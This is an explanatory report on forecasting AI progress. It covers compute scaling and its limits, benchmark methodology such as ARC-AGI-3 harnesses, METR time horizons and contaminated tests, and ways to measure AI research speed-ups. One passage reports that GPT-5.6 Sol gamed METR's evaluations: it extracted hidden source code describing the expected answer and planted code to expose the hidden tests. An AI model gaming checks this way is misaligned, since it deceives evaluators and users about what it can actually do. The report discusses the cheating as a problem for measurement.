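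### Effective compute and its three factors

Forecasters usually project effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the arithmetic, the same chips count for three times as much. Genewein and colleagues split the annual growth into three factors:

> 1.5 (cheaper hardware) × 2.5 (more investment) × 3 (better algorithms) = 11.25

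They round this down to 10 to be conservative. The first factor has the longest record, since compute per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades. The second, growth in investment of about 2.5 times a year, is based only on the past decade and depends on investors. Multiplied together, the two give 3.75, close to the observed growth of about 4 times a year in the compute of the largest training runs. If investment stopped growing, physical compute would grow only 1.5 times a year, or less than eightfold in five years, compared with about 740-fold at 3.75 times a year.

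The algorithmic factor is the least certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability and relating each model's position to its training compute:

> capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k across the families was 0.168. Among the strongest models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

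Because k is the divisor in an exponent, small errors in it change the estimates a lot. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the families, each of which contained only four models. With uncertainty in b included, the estimates of yearly improvement range from a factor of 1 (no improvement) to a factor of 50. The highest estimates came from the Llama 3.1 family. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of them but found no strong reason to exclude them.

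Only the algorithmic factor changes in the next table; hardware stays at 1.5 and investment at 2.5. The value of 2.1 comes from a study of individual innovations described below.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Effective compute growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 740 |
| 2.1 | 7.9 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 11.25 | 180,000 |
| 6 | 22.5 | 5.8 million |
| 50 | 187.5 | 230 billion |

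A forecast that depends on the difference between a 740-fold and a 230-billion-fold increase has very little support. The extremes are unlikely, since other methods tend to give values between about 2 and 10 a year. But respectable work includes values of both 3 and 6, and choosing one over the other changes the five-year total by a factor of 32. Sarma and colleagues want influential compute-based forecasts to undergo hostile outside review and open sensitivity tests, as climate models do. Such a test should include at least a table like this one.

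### Whether efficiency gains depend on scale

Multiplying the three factors assumes that algorithms would improve at the same rate if compute stopped growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measuring how much less compute the models needed with each innovation to reach the same error.

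Most innovations improved efficiency less than twofold, and by about the same factor at every size tested. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the starting point. A 2024 analysis of published language models had estimated a far larger gain, with algorithms becoming 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

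Two changes made up most of the difference because they help more as compute grows. The larger was the switch from LSTMs, an older network design that processes text one token after another, to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to 2023 levels of compute gives a factor of 352. The other change, from the Kaplan balance to the Chinchilla balance, gave a factor of 3.7. Together, the two account for 88% of the reconstructed total gain of 3,360, measured on a logarithmic scale. A developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, would have gained only about a factor of 20 from all the progress over the same years.

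If this is right, anything that limits compute would also slow algorithmic progress, so the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic cases would be wider than if the two were independent. Researchers also couldn't use small experiments to find out which new ideas work best at scale.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. In a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year because each model is larger than the last, but the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about a factor of 2. Anyone who quotes an annual efficiency gain therefore has to name the baseline, and a gain over LSTMs is of little use to a developer who already trains transformers.

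The study's weakness is its own extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extended the curves to budgets typical of models hundreds of times larger. They ran no experiments on data selection, which other researchers credit with large gains, and they covered nothing after 2023. Their total is still a factor of 6.5 below the earlier estimate. The direction of the finding is more certain than the 88% figure, because the advantage of transformers already grew with scale within the range they tested.

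### A five-year projection and what it would need

The largest published estimate of the compute used in a single training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. If the compute used in the largest run grows 4x a year for five years, it will reach about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. At 5x a year, it will reach about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

This rough budget for such runs assumes that a 2023-generation AI chip performs up to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, achieves 40% of that in training, draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking, and rents for $2 an hour. It also assumes that compute gets 1.5 times cheaper each year and that developers train on 20 tokens per parameter.

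| Requirement | 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power with 2023 chips, run of four months | 175 GW | 560 GW |
| Power with chips 8 times as efficient, four months | 22 GW | 70 GW |
| Power with those better chips, ten months | 8 GW | 27 GW |
| Cost of the compute in 2030 | $90 billion | $290 billion |
| Training text | 1,300 trillion tokens | 2,300 trillion tokens |

With the chips of 2023, the larger run would use more electricity than the United States consumes on average. Better chips and a longer run reduce the power needed by a factor of about 20. Even the most favourable case needs about 8 GW for ten months, the output of eight large nuclear reactors. Developers might achieve this if they could spread a run over several sites. Genewein and colleagues add that slow data transfer between thousands of chips can cause diminishing returns from adding hardware.

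In 2024, Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* that developers could probably manage a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. Power was the tightest constraint. Chip production would have allowed about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and data and communication delays would have allowed more. Both compute projections exceed the overall ceiling, by factors of 2.5 and 8, but these gaps equal only 8 to 15 months of growth at the projected growth rates. The ceiling also depends on assumptions about future power plants and chip factories, and anyone relying on it now should replace those assumptions with what companies have since built and ordered.

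Money may be a firmer limit. On the same assumptions, the compute for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $0.7 billion, so the cost of the largest run would have to grow about 130-fold by 2030, to about $90 billion. A few very rich companies might pay that if earlier models had earned enough. Another five years of growth at the same rate would bring the cost to about $12 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. Growth in spending must therefore slow sharply by the mid-2030s at the latest, unless AI has made the economy far larger by then.

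Text looks like a nearer limit. A 2024 study led by Pablo Villalobos estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens is enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grows 4 times a year, runs would reach that size in 2028. Developers may run out of text sooner. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, many train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because smaller models are cheaper to run.

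The scaling law suggests that a developer could train past this limit with little increase in error. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP but has only 300 trillion tokens. If the developer makes the model about four times as large as the usual balance between parameters and tokens would imply, the formula predicts an error only 0.001 higher. The model would, however, cost about four times as much to run. It would also have roughly one token per parameter, which is close to the region where Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fits badly.

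Developers can also repeat text, use images and video, or train on text that models produce. Naively training on a model's own output can make later models worse, but the results can be better if the developer first spends compute on improving the output, for example by generating many solutions and keeping those that pass a check. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved this way, using search to find better moves than its network produced alone and then training the network on them. The rules of chess determine who has won, but much of the knowledge in human writing has no such check.

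Even if developers overcome all these limits, the corrected formula predicts that raising compute from 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would lower the error only from 1.864 to 1.831. The typical probability the model gives to the correct next token would rise from 15.5% to 16.0%. The original and corrected fits disagree about E by 0.12, almost four times the predicted drop in error. The thousandfold increase in compute could still be useful. Many tokens are either easy or impossible to predict, so an average improvement of half a percentage point could reflect large gains on the few tokens that decide whether a proof or a program is correct. How far such gains turn into useful abilities has to be measured separately.

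### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The scaling law covers only pretraining, and developers now spend much of their compute elsewhere. Reinforcement learning trains a model to score highly on tasks rather than to predict human text accurately, so developers measure progress by the share of tasks solved.

Khatri and colleagues measured how this kind of training scales in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that took more than 400,000 chip-hours. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

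> score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ˢ)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the amount that brings half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. If s is 1, ten times M brings 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times M brings 99%. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while many others only helped the model approach it faster. The researchers could predict the result of a single 100,000-chip-hour run from its early part.

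This result is encouraging for planning but less so for unlimited scaling, because each recipe has a ceiling that more compute alone doesn't raise. The ceiling is specific to a model, training method and set of tasks, so a developer can start on a new curve by changing any of them. The largest run was also far smaller than the training runs of leading commercial models, and its tasks had answers that a program could check.

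Computation used at answering time scales differently again. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts and a reliable checker recognises a correct solution. The chance of at least one success is about 51% with 14 independent attempts and over 99% with 100. Extra attempts may not help if they all fail for the same reason or if nobody can tell which answer is right. Longer chains of reasoning can help without an outside checker, but they also use more computation for every answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training models to reason at length improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, but made the models much more expensive to run.

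The philosopher Toby Ord has raised an objection based on the computation that reinforcement learning requires. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he used OpenAI's published charts for its early reasoning models to estimate that an improvement that takes 100 times as much computation at answering time takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He also estimated that matching the benefit of a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take roughly a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

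Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because developers started with so little. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total training cost by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, a further tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The later training stages now use an amount of compute comparable to pretraining, so much of the cheap growth may be over.

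Ord's numbers are less secure than his reasoning about the budget. They come from a few charts by one company, mostly showing results on one mathematics exam, and a better training method could change how much performance a given budget buys. His argument also concerns money spent on a fixed method, so it doesn't show that these models are near a limit. It does weaken forecasts that assume the rapid gains from the first years of reasoning models will continue at the same cost.

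Running many agents at once is another way to use more computation. In research that Genewein and colleagues cite, groups of agents can finish sooner but use more tokens in total, and the benefit depends on how well the task divides into parts. Anyone who claims that scaling will continue therefore has to specify what is growing, because pretraining, reinforcement learning and computation per answer follow different curves and compete for the same chips.

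### Signs that this route is slowing

The clearest warning that scaling is failing would come from developers' own training runs. Before a large run, developers can predict its error by fitting a curve to the results of smaller runs. If the error was well above the prediction in several large runs in a row, even though the data and code were sound, the scaling law would be failing at large scale. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent would be that new methods and tasks stopped raising the maximum performance that training can reach. One disappointing model would be weak evidence, since a poorly chosen learning rate or faulty data can spoil a run.

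Outsiders can watch the inputs to scaling. If compute for the largest training runs grew much more slowly than 4 times a year, that would be a direct sign of slowing. Delays to power connections or cuts in chip orders would usually come earlier. A fall in pretraining compute alone would be ambiguous, because a developer may have moved chips to reinforcement learning or to answering users. It would also help to know how much compute a developer needs to match last year's model. If that amount stopped falling while the largest runs stopped growing, both parts of effective compute would have stalled. Gundlach and colleagues would expect this if limits on compute also hold back algorithms.

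No public estimates of training compute exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can say whether the largest runs have kept up with the projection since 2025. A strong new model doesn't show that they have, because its performance could come from more training compute, better algorithms or longer answers. Developers could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing each model's total training compute, split between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the compute used to produce each reported score.

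## Reading measurements of what AI systems can do

A model's prediction error doesn't reveal which tasks the model can do, so researchers test for that separately. Most of their tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. People usually quote a benchmark score as if it described the model alone, but several other things help to produce it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts them into one expression, which in simplified form is:

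> score = h(θ; test, version, protocol, budget, judge) + error

θ (theta) is the model's ability on the date of the test, and h is whatever turns that ability into a score. The protocol includes the prompts and the harness. The budget is the computation that testers allow for each task, and the judge is the program, person or other model that marks the answers. Costa fits no numbers to the expression, and it is more useful as a checklist. If two tests differ in several of these respects, nobody can tell from the scores alone which difference mattered.

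### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people who completed the same level. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

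ARC Prize tested Astra on the same games with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which treats every developer's models alike, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote between moves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed the record when it grew long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
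| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. With effort at maximum in both harnesses, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 36 points. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, and the run cost about $23,500 instead of $26,100.

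OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much in these games. In July, OpenAI's staff examined an earlier model's attempts, those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When the staff changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

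Which score to use depends on the claim. Someone who claims that a system able to master these games exists can cite 99.9%, because anyone can assemble that system from the model and documented features. Measuring how much models have improved requires comparing scores from the same harness. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's earlier coverage and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison, which is still a very large improvement. TNW also reports that another model, Claude Opus 5, went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia.

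ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean a system has 63% of human ability.

Astra's results are good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar rules from few attempts. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI.

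A developer can change its own results table after publishing it. TNW reports, citing *Fortune*, that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post for Astra. Sol's score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, went from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell.

### How METR obtains a time horizon

A percentage score doesn't measure how hard the tasks were, so METR, a research non-profit, expresses test results as an amount of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model would complete with 50% probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

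METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For some tasks it has no reliable human times, so it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

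Next, METR connects the model to a harness, adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set. Programs score the runs. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model exploited a loophole and correct those scores.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is:

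> p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)ˢ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, H is the 50% horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is ½ whatever the value of s. If H is two hours and s is 0.8, the model would succeed on 84% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 25% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 21 minutes, and its 99% horizon would be 23 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

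Lee's figures in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) and METR's later measurement give this series:

| Model | Released or tested | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

A three-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every three-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task counts as long only if its steps depend on one another, so a thousand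 separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks.

A model's time horizon, like any other score, depends on the version of the test. METR first put GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and the figure for the same model became 3 hours and 34 minutes. In March, METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.

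Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both the old and new sets of tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the new horizons rose 1.206 times as fast as the old ones, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Two models whose horizons differed by a factor of 2 on the old tasks would differ by a factor of about 2.3 on the new ones. Anyone who joins old and new horizons into one line may mistake part of the effect of switching tasks for faster progress.

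### Where the method ran out of hard tasks

METR needs tasks that the model fails to find the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. If a model solves nearly every task, the data contain little evidence of where that length is. Lee's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave an estimate of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns that its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

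In June, METR (2026) had a different problem measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon three ways.

| How METR counts cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
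|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | outside the usable range |

The upper end of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wanted the task done properly, but it may underestimate ability, because a model that found a shortcut might also have managed the honest solution. Counting cheating as success measures skill at finding loopholes, which is a real ability but not the one the tasks were meant to test. METR used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far ahead of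 other leading models. OpenAI also had the right to review the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR has since extended the test in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that needs judgement than at coding. Models designed new AI tests, none of which METR's staff found useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

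Other researchers use "time horizon" for a different quantity. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures Astra's performance when it must answer without writing out its reasoning. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes, on a set of tasks that Astra had nearly saturated. This figure shouldn't be plotted with METR's, because METR's agents can use intermediate steps that this protocol removes.

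### Whether the tasks stand for real work

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that people take it to measure. METR's tasks are mostly about software and are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can mark. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that many of them are therefore unrealistic. None requires an agent to work with others, few penalise a single mistake, and few require the agent to use a scarce resource sparingly. METR itself had listed these differences from real work. Witkin adds that the times for humans to complete the tasks come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

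The effect of biased human times depends on the kind of bias. If the testers took twice as long as real experts at every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but growth from one model to the next would look the same. If unfamiliarity slowed them more on long tasks than on short ones, growth would look too fast. METR accepts that its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project, and compares its testers to new hires or freelancers. So a 16-hour horizon is a poor guide to whether a model could replace an experienced employee for two days.

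The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose roughly in line with the logarithm elsewhere. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes fell within the flat stretch, so it overstates how much ability improved. An equal multiple at longer durations represents more progress.

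In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than benchmarks suggest and that the gap between forecasts and practice is widening. He is right that test designers favour tidy tasks, since software has to mark them. METR itself found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people, instead of software, judged the whole result. But short horizons on messy work don't contradict long ones on tidy tasks. The company data also depend on which jobs employees choose to give the AI, which can change as they come to trust it.

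The problem extends beyond time horizons. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that Anthropic's own index of benchmark results may overstate real improvement because it covers easily checked tasks.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Individual questions in a benchmark can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

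That percentage can't be applied to all 500 problems, because OpenAI had picked out the 138 that looked suspicious. But even a programmer who always wrote correct code could lose marks on at least 82 problems (59.4% of the 138), or about 16% of the benchmark.

The audit also showed that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which is called contamination. This makes the faulty tests a bigger problem, because tests that reject some correct solutions still accept the one the original programmers wrote. A model that remembers that solution can pass where a model that works out its own answer may fail. At the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory as much as better programming. In September, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

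Some scores are still useful despite contamination. Testers can write new problems after a model's training has ended, or keep their problems secret, and compare the results with the model's scores on public problems. A much lower score on unseen problems of equal difficulty would suggest that the model had relied on memory.

Epoch AI also had to correct FrontierMath, its collection of difficult mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) is a corrected version of the hardest section, with 43 problems instead of 50. The wider update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so a flawed test can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

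The best model scored about 5% on the original 50 problems in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on the corrected set in September 2026. These scores aren't from the same test, but wrong official answers can't explain most of the difference. Even if 42% of the original 50 also had wrong official answers, and the 2025 model had solved all of those correctly, its true score would have been only about 47%.

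Astra's 98% on 43 problems means that it missed one. OpenAI presents this score and the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in *GPT-6 Astra* as the most that these tests can measure. Such tests are saturated, meaning that a much better model would get almost the same score. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. FrontierMath's hardest section did so in about 14 months.

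Saturation of a benchmark is good evidence that models have the particular skill its questions require. Mathematicians already know the answers to FrontierMath problems, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a model can choose a worthwhile problem or notice that a conjecture is false.

### Combining many tests into one index

As tests saturate, researchers have to connect old ones to new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this by giving every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale:

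> expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a sets how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. On a benchmark with a = 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty would score 27%, and a model one unit above would score 73%. Going from two units above to four, an equally large improvement, raises the score only from 88% to 98%. The formula therefore accounts for scores bunching up near 100%, provided the models have also taken harder tests. Models that have never taken the same test can still be compared through other models whose tests overlap with theirs.

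On this index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 and o1 scored 142.3, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The zero point and the units are conventions, so Astra's 11% higher score doesn't mean it is 11% more capable than GPT-5. Past scores shift slightly when Epoch AI refits the statistical model behind the index, and a later edition lists o1 at 142.7.

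A single number is most informative when models improve at most things together. If a model became better at mathematics and worse at managing a long project, its index score could rise or stay level depending on how many tests of each kind the index includes. Changing the tests can also change how models rank. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 at launch on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests. That was level with the model Astra replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The company then changed the tests in the index, which changed the ranking within days. In *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, published on 7 September, Astra and Fable 5.1 shared the lead at 53.

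### How little of the public record fits together

Costa originally wanted to forecast AI milestones from public data. He compiled a sample of 62 systems, with a cutoff of 12 August 2026, but couldn't relate the resources used to build models to their abilities, because only seven systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. All 35 systems with openly available parameters had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon. METR had measured 26 of the 27 closed systems, but 19 had no public compute estimate, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample.

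A line fitted to seven points couldn't isolate the effect of compute. The missing values are also not random, because companies decide what to disclose. For frontier models, there is therefore very little public evidence that a given amount of compute will produce a given time horizon.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73%, came from METR's programme. An error in METR's tasks or curve fitting could affect all 52, so they are not independent confirmations. But 73% probably overstates METR's share, because the record has both a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 systems, which would account for all 52 results. If each pair counted as one result, METR's share would be 26 of 45, or 58%.

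The preprint has other limits. Costa is its only author, and he chose systems partly because they had the records his planned analysis needed. His 62 systems don't include every AI model, and he lists four known omissions. He also excludes private data, so a developer may know much more about how compute relates to ability. The main gap would still be fairly easy to reduce. METR could measure a series of open models whose training compute is public, and other groups could repeat the tests with their own tasks.

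### Checking discoveries made with AI

Developers increasingly cite new discoveries as evidence of what their systems can do. A new result can't have leaked into the training data as a finished answer, but there is no answer key to compare it with, so checking it requires other methods.

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program can check every step. If the program accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. A human still has to check that the formal statement means what its author claims. For example, someone might define a class of objects with conditions that contradict each other. Lean will accept a proof of a theorem about all such objects, but the theorem is true only because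 none exist.

Experts have to check manuscripts that lack a Lean proof, which may take months, and they can miss a gap in a long argument. OpenAI warned that these results could contain errors. Until experts have read them, the manuscripts are evidence that the model can write plausible mathematics, but weaker evidence that it can prove new theorems.

In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter, *AI #196*, that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and that Anthropic had then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim, but a Lean proof is unusually easy to check. Anyone with the file can run the checker, and mathematicians need to inspect only the statement, definitions and assumptions to know what has been proved.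 The shorter proof is no more certain than the original, but it may help people understand the argument.

Lean can't show who had the ideas or how often a model succeeds. A benchmark has a fixed number of questions, so its score estimates a success rate, but a count of 722 manuscripts doesn't unless we also know how many problems the model tried and how OpenAI chose them. One correct proof shows that a system, perhaps with help, succeeded at least once. That refutes the claim that AI can never produce new mathematics, but it isn't enough to support a claim about AGI. A person who proves new theorems can usually learn an office job too, but AI abilities are much less even. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

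Credit for a discovery is harder to assign outside mathematics. On 23 September, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Laboratory experiments that establish what the enzymes do can't determine how much credit Claude and the scientists each deserve.

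For that, outsiders would need dated records of what the researchers already believed, what they gave Claude and what it proposed. Anthropic could also repeat the work with a model that had never seen the group's findings and give it only data that were public before the project. If that model proposed the same enzyme system, the case that AI can find such things by itself would be much stronger. If it succeeded only when given the Copenhagen findings, Claude may still have saved the scientists time, but the result would give little evidence about whether AI could have made the discovery without them.

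## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Recursive improvement can work only if AI speeds up AI research, and benchmark scores don't measure that. Companies and researchers have other evidence, but it concerns four different quantities:

- the share of code that AI writes
- the time that AI saves on a task
- research output, or how many useful results a team produces in a given time
- the rate of AI progress, or how quickly new models improve

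A large rise in any of these can leave the next one almost unchanged.

### From lines of code to faster progress

AI can write 100% of a program's code without saving the programmer any time, because checking the code may take her longer than writing it would have.

When AI does save time on one kind of task, the saving shrinks once it is spread over a whole job. Suppose that 60% of a researcher's work becomes ten times faster and the rest doesn't change. A job that took 100 hours now takes 6 + 40 = 46 hours, so the whole is 2.2 times faster. The general formula is:

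> speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If the 60% took no time, the job would still take 40 hours, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2.5 times.

The maximum speedup rises steeply as p, the share of work AI handles, approaches 100%. It is 10 times at 90%, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that nearly all research tasks could be automated while progress still waited for one human activity, such as setting the direction. Automating that last activity might speed up progress enormously but barely change the measured share of automated tasks.

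More research output doesn't guarantee faster progress. A team with twice as many good ideas and the same number of chips can't test them all, and some of its extra results will duplicate others. Models can also improve faster because their developer bought more chips. A run of strong new models is therefore weak evidence that AI is speeding up research.

### Randomised trials of AI coding tools

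The best-known measurement of time saved comes from a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, as METR researcher Kwa (2026) points out.

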